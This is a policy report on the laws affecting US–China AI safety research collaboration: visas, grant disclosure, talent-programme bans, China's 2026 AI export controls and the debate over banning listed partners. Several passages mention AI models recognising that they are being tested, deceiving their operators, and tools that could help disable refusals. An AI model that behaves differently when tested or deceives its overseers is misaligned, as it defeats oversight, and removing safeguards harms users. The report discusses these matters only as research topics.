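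Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In July 2026, however, he accused China of interfering in American elections, and an opinion article first carried by Fox News, *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), urged him to reverse his decision on the students. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked Rubio to cancel every Chinese student's F-1 and J-1 visa, according to Prokerala's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas*. A Chinese student starting a five-year doctorate has to allow for several policy changes before finishing.

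If the government revokes only a student's visa, he can often stay in the United States and continue studying. A visa is permission to travel to the country and ask to enter, and the government tracks a student's status separately, in a database called SEVIS. The government may still try to deport him because of the revocation, and if he travels abroad, he needs a new visa to return. In 2025 the government also ended thousands of SEVIS records, then restored them in late April after students filed dozens of lawsuits.

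### Length of stay and the courts

Foreign students in the United States can normally stay for as long as their course lasts. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule, since blocked by a federal court, that would have limited their stay to four years unless they applied for an extension. University associations objected that most doctoral programmes take longer than that, according to the American Council on Education's *Federal Court Blocks DHS Rule Ending Duration of Status for International Students* (2026). A Chinese doctoral student in AI would have faced another government review midway through a thesis.

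Judge F. Dennis Saylor blocked the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect, and struck it down on 16 November. NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators that helped bring the case, reports that he faulted the department for not properly considering SEVIS as a less burdensome alternative. He also held that the rule's limits on changing course or university exceeded the department's legal powers. The government can still appeal.

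Foreign science graduates can stay and work in the United States for up to three years after graduation under a scheme called Optional Practical Training. 凤凰网 reports that in October 2026 the department also proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first application and $30,000 for an extension. A university would have to pay this to keep a new PhD in the laboratory under the scheme while they finished a paper.

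Individual visa refusals are harder to challenge in court than rules. Under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability, people outside the United States generally can't ask an American court to review a visa refusal. The Supreme Court made a narrow exception for refusals that burden an American's constitutional rights in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), where American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist speak in person. The professors lost because the government only had to give a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason". An American scientist could make the same argument for a Chinese visitor, but the government could probably cite Proclamation 10043 as its reason.

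Two rulings on other entry bans give applicants a little more room to sue. In June 2026, Judge Tanya Chutkan allowed Iranian green-card applicants to continue a suit because they were challenging State Department policies, not individual decisions (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Green Card Seekers' Travel Ban Suit Survives Dismissal*, 2026). In an earlier case, another judge found that she couldn't help applicants who had already been refused but might be able to help those still in "administrative processing" (Bloomberg Law, *Visa Lottery Winners' Travel Ban Suit Scores Partial Victory*).

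Administrative processing is an extra check with no fixed length, and a Chinese scientist can lose an academic year waiting for it to finish. The Congressional Research Service notes that most courts that have considered the question allow applicants to sue over unreasonable delay. An applicant who wins such a case gets a decision, which may be a refusal.

### Britain's scheme starts from the subject

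Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), introduced in 2007, requires many foreign postgraduates to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa to study certain subjects. The government extended it to researchers in 2021. It covers subjects, including artificial intelligence at research level, that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology.

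An applicant describes the planned research and gives details of past study, jobs, publications and funding. The certificate applies to that research at that university, so a student who changes topic may need a new one. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other allied countries don't need a certificate. Officials also consider the applicant's background, and a degree from a military-linked university can count against them.

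The main difference from Proclamation 10043 is that British officials have to look at the proposed research in every case, whereas American officials first ask whether the applicant has a disqualifying tie and then whether an exemption applies. The student could therefore explain to British officials that he wants to find out how a model detects that it is being tested. This gives safety research a chance to be judged on its content, but does not guarantee approval. The Foreign Office refused 1,104 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, up from 128 in 2020, according to figures it released to the Guardian. The number rose partly because the scheme expanded between those years.

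### What a grant applicant must disclose

A disclosure duty requires a researcher to report a tie but does not forbid it. Most of what an American scientist reports on a grant form is legal, though an official may still use the information to ask for mitigation or to apply a separate ban.

NSF (2025) told universities that proposals submitted from 2 December 2025 must include certification that everyone in a senior role has already completed the annual security training. Universities must also certify their position on contracts with Confucius Institutes, which are language and culture centres backed by the Chinese government.

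Each senior researcher then completes two main forms. The biographical sketch lists academic and professional appointments at home and abroad, paid or unpaid, including visiting and honorary ones. The form on current and pending support lists her other projects and the resources that support them, such as foreign grants, laboratory space, or a visiting student whose salary a foreign university pays. She also provides a list of recent co-authors, which NSF uses mainly to avoid choosing reviewers with a conflict of interest.

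A researcher must report a trip that somebody else pays for if its purpose is research and it takes up working time. She doesn't normally have to report a trip to a conference or workshop on the federal forms, but many universities require staff to declare it internally.

After winning an NSF grant, a researcher reports changes in her support each year. If her university discovers that she left out support she already had when she applied, it has 30 days to tell NSF.

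### The ban on malign talent programmes

China and other countries run recruitment programmes that offer scientists abroad money, laboratories or titles. US law prohibits researchers on federal grants from taking part in programmes it calls malign. Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements* explains that the leaders of NSF projects funded since 20 May 2024 must certify every year that they are not in a malign programme. Researchers who are in one can't serve as senior personnel.

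The CHIPS and Science Act defines a malign programme by its sponsor and its terms. The sponsor must be China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, an organisation based in one of those countries, or an institution or programme that the Pentagon has named under section 1286. The programme must also give the researcher a benefit in return for accepting at least one of several objectionable terms, which include passing on unpublished data without authorisation, recruiting other scientists to the programme, hiding the arrangement, and leaving her American university off her papers. The benefit can be free travel or an honorary title, so even an unpaid post can qualify.

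The same act protects ordinary scientific contact. Researchers can publish, attend international conferences, take part in open and reciprocal research projects, and advise foreign students. The protection does not cover activities funded, organised or managed by an institution or programme on the 1286 lists. It depends on whether the work is open and who sponsors it, so it covers alignment research on the same terms as other open science.

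### Foreign gifts and false certificates

Universities also have to report foreign money. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act has long required them to tell the Education Department about gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year from any foreign source. NSF also collects annual reports of support worth $50,000 or more from sources linked to China or another country of concern. It revised the timetable for these reports in 2025. If a Chinese company gave an American university's safety laboratory $60,000 and nothing else, the university would report it to NSF but not under section 117.

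Making a false statement about a foreign tie can be a crime even if the tie was legal. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, joined China's Thousand Talents Plan when no law forbade it. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about it and of tax offences. His case was part of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ended in 2022. Prosecutors must also show that the false statement could have influenced a government decision. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, because prosecutors had not shown that a form he gave his university could have had that effect.

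Universities mostly face civil claims under the False Claims Act. In 2023 Stanford paid $1.9 million to settle allegations that it had omitted foreign support for about a dozen researchers from grant proposals. The settlement didn't establish liability, but it gives research offices a reason to ask about every foreign tie, including ones the federal forms may not cover.

### The student and the professor

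The student's first degree may decide whether he can join the hypothetical project. Proclamation 10043 would probably keep him out if the degree is from Beihang, whatever he wants to study. His chances are better if it is from Tsinghua, but there is no public list he can check to be sure.

Suppose he gets his visa, and a workshop in Singapore accepts the team's paper. The professor can go, and she probably doesn't need to put the trip on her NSF forms, even if the organisers pay for it, but she should tell her university. If an institution on the 1286 list organises the workshop, she should get advice first, because the act's protection for conferences would no longer apply.

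The student takes a much greater risk by going. If his visa has expired or the government has revoked it, he needs a new one before he can return, and a consular officer will review his background again. A refusal would leave him outside the United States halfway through his doctorate, and a court would be unlikely to help. He might sensibly present the paper by video. The grant forms matter less for him, since doctoral students don't usually count as senior personnel.

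Then the Chinese colleague's university offers the professor an unpaid visiting post for the summer. She must list the post on her biographical sketch. Whether she may accept it depends on the offer letter. If the university wants her to recruit American scientists to its programme, or to leave her own university off her papers, the post would probably count as part of a malign talent programme. If the university offers only a desk and a title, the talent-programme rules allow her to accept. NSF's planned ban would still bar her from the post if the university is a listed institution.

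If the colleague came to her laboratory for the summer instead, he would probably need a J visa, and his job at Beihang could be enough for a refusal. Even if he were refused, he could still email her the test questions from Beijing.

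## China's own controls on sharing AI research abroad

When the colleague in Beijing emails his test questions to the professor, he also has to follow Chinese law. China controls the export of technology and data, and in October 2026 it proposed extending its technology controls to much of advanced AI. The new controls would mostly not apply to joint work on models that are already public, but they might cover unpublished work on the largest Chinese models.

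### The October 2026 proposal

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that either cannot be exported or need an export licence. The ministries in charge have revised it several times since 2001, and in 2020 they added some AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok depends on. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* interprets the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China believes it leads the world in them.

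The commerce and science ministries proposed 40 more entries on 16 October 2026 and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three are about AI, and the rest are about biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The commerce ministry said the AI controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and alter malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

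The table lists the main AI entries as described by the ministry, Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), and 荣's Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026).

| | Prohibited | Restricted (licence needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten; models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service |
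| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that pass any of several tests, such as coordinating 60 agents at once or using 200 outside tools |
| Chips and clusters | None described | Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 chips |
| Cyberattack | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |

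Whether a model is restricted depends on its ranking at the time of export, so a model that moves up a leaderboard could become restricted halfway through a joint project.

None of these entries is a method for aligning or interpreting models, but some safety testing comes close to the two entries on cyberattack. To test whether a model can write self-altering malware, a team has to build software that gets it to try, and officials might class that software as prohibited technology, for which no licence is available.

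### What stays free and what needs an automatic licence

The proposal exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. According to 荣, a journalist, this exempts the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, two Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters. By the same reading, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because it is also over the limit and Baidu has kept it closed. The ministry hasn't named any models.

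This exemption is narrower than the American fundamental research exclusion because it applies only once the technology is public, and an intention to publish isn't enough. Token Runner points out that a new open-source release is not exempt. If the technology is on the restricted list, the developer needs a licence to release it.

The licence should be easy to get. In a ministry Q&A carried by 凤凰网, a spokesperson said that automatic licences, approved more or less on filing, would be available for open-source releases, joint research "using overseas resources", work on international standards, and technology that Chinese companies send to their own computing centres abroad. The sender still has to file, so officials learn what is being sent and to whom. The spokesperson didn't explain what counts as using overseas resources. A project that runs on a British university's computers would probably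 count, but one in which the British side only receives code might not.

Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but installing one on a foreign partner's servers would need a licence. A Western safety team would therefore have much the same limited access to a closed Chinese model as to a closed American one. AsiaOne cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about going further and limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

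### Registration since October

The licence requirements would take effect with the final catalogue. In the meantime, exporters must register with the Ministry of Commerce before sending any of the proposed technologies abroad, a rule in force since 16 October. They give the ministry details of the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. Registration covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes of owner or controller to a foreign party, and anything else the ministry specifies. It also covers exports already under way. Exporters have to work out for themselves whether their technology is among those proposed.

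These cases apply more to companies than to laboratories, and 荣 traces the proposal partly to a company dispute. Manus, a start-up that built a well-known AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. A university that lets a foreign partner use its code is acting on a much smaller scale, but it may still be licensing the code for use abroad if the code is on the list.

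Companies have registered open releases as well as commercial deals. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff report, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for both. That was six days after the announcement, so registration can be quick, at least for prominent companies.

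### Datasets, logs and evaluation results

China has separate export rules for data. The Data Security Law of 2021 sets the strictest protections for core data, which concerns national security and the foundations of the economy, and somewhat looser ones for important data. Organisations must pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, covers information about individuals.

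In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, relaxed these rules. Data from academic cooperation can now leave the country without an assessment or other export procedure if it contains no personal information or important data. Senders may assume that data isn't important unless the authorities have told them it is or published a notice saying so. The colleague can therefore email test questions he wrote and records of a public model's computations as it answers them.

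Logs of real conversations are harder to send, because people tell chatbots their names, illnesses and debts. Most organisations can export non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without filing anything. If the logs include sensitive details, such as health or financial records, the sender needs either a certificate or a standard contract filed with the regulator, or a security assessment if the details cover 10,000 people or more. A laboratory can avoid most of this work by sending invented conversations instead.

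Evaluation results are usually scores, which are easy to share. But rules from 2021 forbid anyone to give a foreign organisation details of an undisclosed flaw in a network product, unless that organisation makes the product. If an AI agent finds a new flaw in a Chinese router during a test, the team can't pass the details to a British partner. It is less clear whether the rules cover a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, because officials wrote them for ordinary software and hardware.

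Under rules from 2018, publicly funded scientists must also give their institution the data behind a paper before publication if a foreign journal asks for that data.

### The counter-espionage law

China's counter-espionage law had mainly protected state secrets and intelligence. In 2023 it was widened to cover other documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase the law doesn't define. The offence still involves stealing, buying or illegally providing such material, so researchers who follow the data rules should be safe. However, they can't be sure officials will agree that sharing an unpublished safety test of a Chinese model is legal, and the penalties for being wrong are severe.

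Institutions may hold back more than the law requires. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign universities off from its dissertations and conference papers, citing the data-export rules. Much of that material was ordinary scholarship that Chinese readers could still access.

### An interpretability tool for a British partner

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai has written a program that searches a model's recorded computations for signs of deception. It wants a British university to try the program before publication.

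The laboratory probably won't need a licence if it sends only the program and the program works on any open-weight model. None of the entries described so far covers such a tool. Under the ordinary rules for unrestricted technology, the laboratory would only have to register any export contract. It can ask the ministry if it is unsure.

The laboratory would have more trouble if it had built the program around an unreleased model with more than 2 trillion parameters. The British team would need the model's weights to run the full test, and sending them would mean exporting restricted technology. Even without the weights, a program fitted closely to one model could reveal that model's design. The laboratory would be wise to register now and expect to need a licence once the catalogue is final. It could ask for an automatic licence on the ground that the test is joint research using British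 computers.

It could also keep the model and the program in Shanghai and let the British team submit questions through a website. The team would then see the program's results but couldn't check how it produced them.

The laboratory could instead release the program to everyone. It would need at most an automatic licence, and anyone could then use the program without permission. This would be a good result for most tools, but a tool that finds the computations behind a model's refusals can also help someone disable them, so a careful laboratory might want one trusted partner to examine it first. If the tool counted as restricted technology, sharing it privately could take longer than publishing it.

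### Travel by Chinese AI researchers

Chinese law gives officials several ways to stop a researcher from travelling abroad, none of them specific to AI. Under the counter-espionage law, state security authorities can bar a citizen from leaving for a set period if they think the trip could endanger national security or seriously harm national interests. The exit and entry law contains a similar power. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and staff at public universities generally need their employer's permission for work trips.

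Press accounts describe informal pressure aimed at AI in particular. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to its sources, officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. The newspaper described this as advice rather than a ban, and said people who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A year later, the Financial Times reported that officials had told the two co-founders of Manus not to leave China while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

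These reports rely mostly on unnamed sources and concern company employees, especially those who know commercial secrets. They don't show that China prevents safety researchers from traveling abroad. Tsinghua scientists took part in the London dialogue in April 2026, and Concordia's delegation visited San Francisco in October. Interpretability researchers at DeepSeek may have less freedom to travel than either group, because their work requires access to the company's unreleased models.

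### Whether safety research gets separate treatment

Neither the October announcement nor the spokesperson's answers mention alignment or interpretability. Safety comes up mainly as a reason for control, since the ministry wants to stop dangerous technology from spreading and to keep AI under human control. The proposal classifies technology by its power, its use and how it leaves the country, and makes no allowance for projects whose purpose is safety.

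Some safety work could still benefit from the automatic licences. Test methods that Chinese scientists bring to an international standards body would qualify, which may help Zhou Bowen's effort to get countries to recognise each other's test results. The spokesperson also promised easier exports for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

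Other Chinese rules encourage safety work without making it easier to share abroad. A new Article 20 in the amended Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention but sets no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that ten agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research in April 2026. China's legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 notes that no official draft of a comprehensive AI law has appeared.

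## The case for ending work with listed Chinese institutions, safety research included

The House Select Committee on China wants federal agencies to stop funding research with any institution on a US restricted-party list, whatever the topic. It argues that China uses foreign research while sharing little of its own, citing CNKI's restrictions on foreign users as an example.

When NSF announced its ban on listed partners in July, the House Select Committee on China (2026) called it "commonsense" and asked other agencies to follow. The committee reasoned that the government had already judged the listed institutions to be security or foreign-policy risks, and that most universities had not adopted such a ban voluntarily. NSF also wants to preserve international collaboration, so it may not accept all of the committee's arguments.

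The committee writes mostly about weapons, but its argument extends to safety research. It argues that listed institutions serve China's military, that joint work gives these institutions skills that papers don't, and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for this. It also thinks officials have failed to identify the risky projects, and it distrusts exceptions based on how researchers label their work. Some analysts instead favor restricting China because they think slowing its AI would itself make the world safer.

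### How the committee counted joint papers

The House Select Committee on China draws its evidence mainly from three studies of published papers. In *CCP on the Quad* (2024), Republican staff searched for papers that acknowledged Defense Department funding and had an author at a Chinese institution. *Fox in the Henhouse* (September 2025) counted more recent Defense Department papers, and *Containment Breach* (December 2025) counted Energy Department papers.

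| | *CCP on the Quad* | *Fox in the Henhouse* | *Containment Breach* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Defense Department | Defense Department | Energy Department |
| Period | 2014–2024 | June 2023–June 2025 | June 2023–June 2025 |
| Papers with Chinese partners | 8,829 | About 1,400 | About 4,350 |
| Of these, with China's "defense research and industrial base" | More than 2,000 | More than 700 | About 2,200 |

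The two later studies used Dimensions, a publications database whose owner, Digital Science (2025), publicly supported the committee's work. Investigators then checked the Chinese partners for military projects and links to talent programmes, mostly using Chinese-language sources.

The counts show that joint work was common, but they measure military ties less precisely. The committee's "defense research and industrial base" includes about 60 universities that a Chinese defence-industry agency helps to supervise, such as Tsinghua and Peking University. A paper co-written by a Tsinghua mathematician can therefore count as defence-linked even if neither the work nor the mathematician has anything to do with weapons. Energy Department papers often acknowledge a contract covering a whole national laboratory, so it is hard to tell how much support a given paper received.

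Some published totals also differ. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives about 800 defence-linked Pentagon papers, while the report gives just over 700. The report mentions over 300 grants, but The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* gives about 700.

AI and autonomy account for 695 of the 8,829 Pentagon papers in the 2024 study. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Beihang and two American universities. These processes are a mathematical model of an agent choosing one action after another under uncertainty. A US Navy grant for planning missions with swarms of autonomous machines funded the American side. Alignment researchers use the same mathematics to study how AI agents pursue goals.

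### Military ties and the accuracy of the lists

The House Select Committee on China says that China's military-civil fusion strategy applies, to varying degrees, to every Chinese institution that does research. It says that, after the military's own academies, the universities with the strongest military ties are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group that includes Beihang. According to the committee, these universities spend about half of their research budgets on projects with clear military uses, and up to half of their PhD graduates go to work in the defence sector.

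Those figures are also consistent with a good deal of civilian work, and a listing applies equally to a missile engineer and someone who writes test questions for chatbots. The House Select Committee on China calls the lists "vetted national security determinations", but one of them, the Unverified List, records only failed checks.

The committee thinks the lists' main fault is that they leave too much out. The Pentagon's 1286 list included six of China's defence-designated laboratories, although an Air Force research institute had identified dozens. It also still included the Thousand Talents Program, which China had merged into another programme in 2019. The committee therefore wants to bar federally funded work with all 58 universities it counts as co-supervised by the defence agency, whether or not they are listed.

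Adding Tsinghua and Peking University to the lists would affect AI safety more than the present lists do, because the two universities do much of China's safety research. The evidence for listing them is weaker than the evidence for listing Beihang. Supporters reply that nobody outside China can tell which departments share their work with the military, so a rule has to cover the whole institution.

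### Skills that don't appear in papers

American policy has long left basic research open on the theory that anyone can read the results anyway. The committee replies that partners learn more than readers do. Partners see raw data and failed experiments, ask experts questions, and find out early where a field is going. In the hypothetical project, the colleague at Beihang would learn which methods of searching a model's computations had wasted six months, and he could use that knowledge on a model built for the military.

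The main AI case cited by the House Select Committee on China concerns a professor who worked at UCLA from 2002 to 2020 and received at least $30 million in federal grants. While there, he joined several Chinese talent programmes. He returned to China in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the committee describes as state-backed. The institute recruited more than 30 scientists educated at leading American and British universities, many from his old group. He has compared its importance to that of China's early nuclear and satellite programmes.

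His institute has also worked on alignment. In 2022 its researchers and colleagues at UCLA published a paper in *Science Robotics* on matching a robot's values to those of the person it works with. This supports the committee's case because a partner who learns from alignment work may also be building more capable systems in the same laboratory.

But most of the expertise in this case moved with the people who had it. A ban on joint papers would not have stopped the professor from moving to Beijing, and his former students could still have followed him. The committee responds that joint work has continued since he left. It found at least seven recent papers by the institute's researchers that acknowledged Pentagon research funding.

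The committee's evidence for military use is stronger in other fields. Two aerospace researchers from Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, studied under a Duke professor and later worked on Chinese defence projects in related areas. The committee also obtained a document that it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Its writers say a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". They may have exaggerated the partnership's value, but they did at least claim a military benefit.

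These cases involve years of training or close collaboration, and a shared byline is much weaker evidence that anyone passed on a useful skill. The paper counts couldn't have settled whether research had reached China's military, since the committee asked the Pentagon for "damage assessments" to find out. The Pentagon scheduled assessments to begin within 45 days of a 9 December 2025 memo, according to the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI*.

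### Public money and what America gets back

Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the Senate bill to bar work with listed partners, said that China's Communist Party should not get "a single dime, directly or indirectly" of American research funding. *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes both Banks and Moolenaar, who said that taxpayer-funded research must never benefit America's adversaries.

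In most joint projects, the American grant pays for the American side. The committee's figure of $2.5 billion is the total value of the Pentagon grants behind the joint papers. Those grants also paid for other work, so the figure doesn't show how much the joint papers cost or how much money went to China. The committee replies that the government pays researchers to develop expertise as well as to write papers, so a partner who acquires that expertise benefits from the grant without receiving any money.

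Defenders of joint work say it benefits both sides. The House Select Committee on China calls this unsupported, because it knows of no comprehensive study that asked American scientists what data, equipment or skills they had gained from Chinese partners. The criticism is fair, but such a study might equally have shown large gains. The committee also objects that China restricts access to its own research. It cites a survey in which 26% of foreign scholars said they had been denied access to archives in China, which is more relevant to historians than to AI researchers.

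Supporters of a ban can fairly say that it would not restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models or published papers. But American teams would lose access to unpublished knowledge, such as a Chinese group's experience of which safety tests its models had learned to recognise. By the committee's own reasoning about skill, that knowledge could be valuable.

### Why supporters distrust case-by-case review

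The House Select Committee on China found that Pentagon offices didn't share their assessments of applicants' foreign ties, even when they reviewed the same scientist. Officials aimed to check about a fifth of awards after making them, without prioritizing those that required mitigation. The Energy Department did no such checks, and its research security office had only two contract analysts for Chinese-language sources.

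The committee also thinks universities have the wrong incentives, because they gain from grants and partnerships but bear little of the security risk. It describes emails in which a University of Maryland professor told Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, that a research contract might go ahead if Huawei called it a gift. An internal investigation blamed clerical errors for the later failure to disclose the money. In 2024 the university paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it had left foreign support out of grant proposals.

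The Association of American Universities says the existing safeguards work and violations are rare. Many of the papers the committee counted probably broke no rule. Under the Pentagon's 2023 framework, only current participation in a malign talent programme led to automatic refusal, and work with a listed university could go ahead with mitigation. When a paper has a Beihang co-author, a reviewer may therefore have known about the risk and accepted it.

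The committee itself proposes shared assessments and checks on every award that requires mitigation, which would improve review. The committee's supporters can reply that a list is far easier to apply. Two analysts could not have properly investigated the partners behind 4,350 papers in two years. But bans also need enforcing, and the committee found NASA-funded papers with Chinese co-authors that may have violated the Wolf Amendment.

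### The word "safety" on a proposal

The House Select Committee on China has argued against exceptions similar to one for safety research. It complains that individual scientists and grant managers often decide whether a project is "fundamental", and that both have reasons to say yes. Its report *From Ph.D. to PLA* argues that the "fundamental" label itself makes research easier to exploit. The committee also rejects limiting restrictions to a few critical technologies, because it believes China can put even climate research to military use.

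Names can mislead as well. Several Chinese laboratories have "national defence" in their Chinese names but leave it out in English. In AI, the word *anquan* adds to the problem because it can mean either safety or security. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which appears in *Fox in the Henhouse*, does AI research and also runs ranges where teams practise cyberattack and defence. An American official who read that a partner worked on AI *anquan* would have to find out which meaning applied.

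An agency could deal with some of this by judging a project's content, as Britain does for research visas. It could permit a specific method, such as searching a public model's computations for signs of deception, whatever the applicant called it. Supporters of a ban answer that the applicant would still write the description and that the work could change after approval. They also doubt that some safety methods can be kept from improving a model's capabilities, which would make even an honest label unreliable.

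### Slowing China's AI as a safety measure

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that America needs a comfortable lead over China so that it can give up some of that lead to work on safety. If the lead were only a few months, the leading developer would have little time to fix a dangerous model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued similarly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) for denying China advanced chips, so that democracies have a few more years to build powerful AI carefully.

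Aschenbrenner is mainly worried about stolen model weights and technical secrets, and Amodei about chips. Their argument extends to joint alignment papers only if such work would speed up Chinese AI enough to matter, and if the harm from that would outweigh the benefits of the research. A Chinese model that deceives its operators could harm people everywhere, so a method that helps Chinese developers detect deception has some value for Americans too.

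A supporter of the ban can accept this and say that Americans should publish the method so that Chinese developers can use it without a joint project. That works if the paper contains everything they need. But the committee considers joint work dangerous because it passes on practical skill that papers leave out. If papers do leave out much of that skill, Chinese developers may apply the method badly, which makes publication a weaker substitute for joint work.

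### Waivers, and what would change supporters' minds

People who distrust labels tend to prefer waivers to exemptions, because an exemption would let a professor decide that her own project counted as safety research, whereas an official could refuse her a waiver. The 2026 bill would allow waivers for critical security, scientific or public health interests, with notice to Congress "to prevent abuse". If officials never granted them, as Hecker would expect, the bill would be a complete ban in practice. Supporters think it reasonable for waivers to be rare.

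The committee has indicated that it still wants to know whether joint research reached China's military, and whether American scientists brought back anything that the Pentagon or the Energy Department later used. Assessments that found little Chinese military use and large American gains would weaken its case. For alignment research, the most persuasive evidence would probably be a safety problem that an American team solved only because a listed partner shared unpublished work. Those who want to slow China would also need evidence that the exchange hadn't made Chinese models much more capable.

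Such findings wouldn't answer Banks's objection to public money helping the Chinese state at all. Private funding might answer it, since his bill covers federally funded work. It wouldn't satisfy people who worry mainly about passing on skills, because a scientist can share the same knowledge whoever pays for the meeting. Moolenaar's earlier SAFE Research Act would have restricted federally funded scientists from sharing unpublished results or expertise with prohibited institutions even after their grants had ended.

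## The case for keeping all basic research open

University associations and scientific societies want the government to guard a few sensitive projects closely and leave other basic research open, whatever its subject. Under this approach, the professor in the hypothetical project could normally keep working with her Chinese colleague.

President Reagan made a version of this position official policy in 1985, when he directed agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify anything they needed to control. Its supporters today disagree about how much to restrict. In October 2025 the heads of two university associations, AAU and APLU (2025), asked Congress to drop Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act, but they accepted that some collaborations must be prohibited for national security. The Computing Research Association (2026), which has more than 200 member organisations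 in North America, opposes OMB's proposed ban on foreign collaborations. It said any further restrictions should cover only high-risk countries and entities that export-control and sanctions law already identifies. NSF's ban on listed partners is fairly close to that, so someone who opposes OMB's rule may still accept NSF's.

### Publication and access to Chinese science

Supporters of openness argue that restricting basic research protects little, because scientists publish their results anyway. *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (Zhu, 2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, quotes Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist who works with Chinese colleagues on quantum materials. He said Stanford forbids classified research and most proprietary research on campus. He thinks the government should deal with real security risks but called them "a nonissue" for research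 at most American universities.

The Defense Department took a similar position in guidance it updated in August 2025, writing that "attempts to constrain the open research environment are likely to be counterproductive". AAU and APLU quoted this passage to Congress. The department has since acted against work with listed institutions, so the guidance may no longer describe its policy.

Supporters also argue that the United States would lose access to the best work in many fields. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities told the Washington Post that some members of Congress still think America has "a monopoly on knowledge", according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner make the fullest version of this argument in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*,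 published by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy. They report that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell from over 35% in 2000 to under 18% in 2023, while China's output grew rapidly. They conclude that cutting ties would not stop China's progress but would make it harder for Americans to see what China was doing.

Simon and Wagner's evidence that China leads comes largely from the Nature Index, a count of papers in 145 selected journals. Chinese institutions hold all top ten places in chemistry and eight of the top ten in the physical sciences. In a newer ranking for applied sciences, Chinese researchers produced 56% of the output and Americans about 10%. Simon and Wagner acknowledge that about 57% of citations to Chinese papers come from within China, while 37% of citations to American papers come from within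 the United States. They also acknowledge that America still leads in biology and health. None of these rankings measures alignment or interpretability research, so they don't show that American safety researchers would lose as much as chemists would.

The arguments about publication and access partly conflict. If papers contain nearly everything useful, Americans can read China's papers and lose little by ending joint work. But if partners learn much more than readers, so do Chinese partners, which worries the House Select Committee on China. Kivelson clearly believes that partners learn more, because he wants to discuss the details of experiments with the people who ran them. A supporter of openness can accept this and argue that America gains more than it gives away wherever China is ahead. That case then depends on the field, and nobody has measured which side learns more from joint work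 on alignment.

### Existing safeguards and lawful work

AAU and APLU told Congress that the current disclosure rules, training and risk reviews "are working". They praised the Defense Department's practice of reviewing each project separately, which lets it keep useful collaborations and see where other countries are ahead. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2026) also wants individual assessment, and supports safeguards against theft, hidden commitments and demonstrable security risks.

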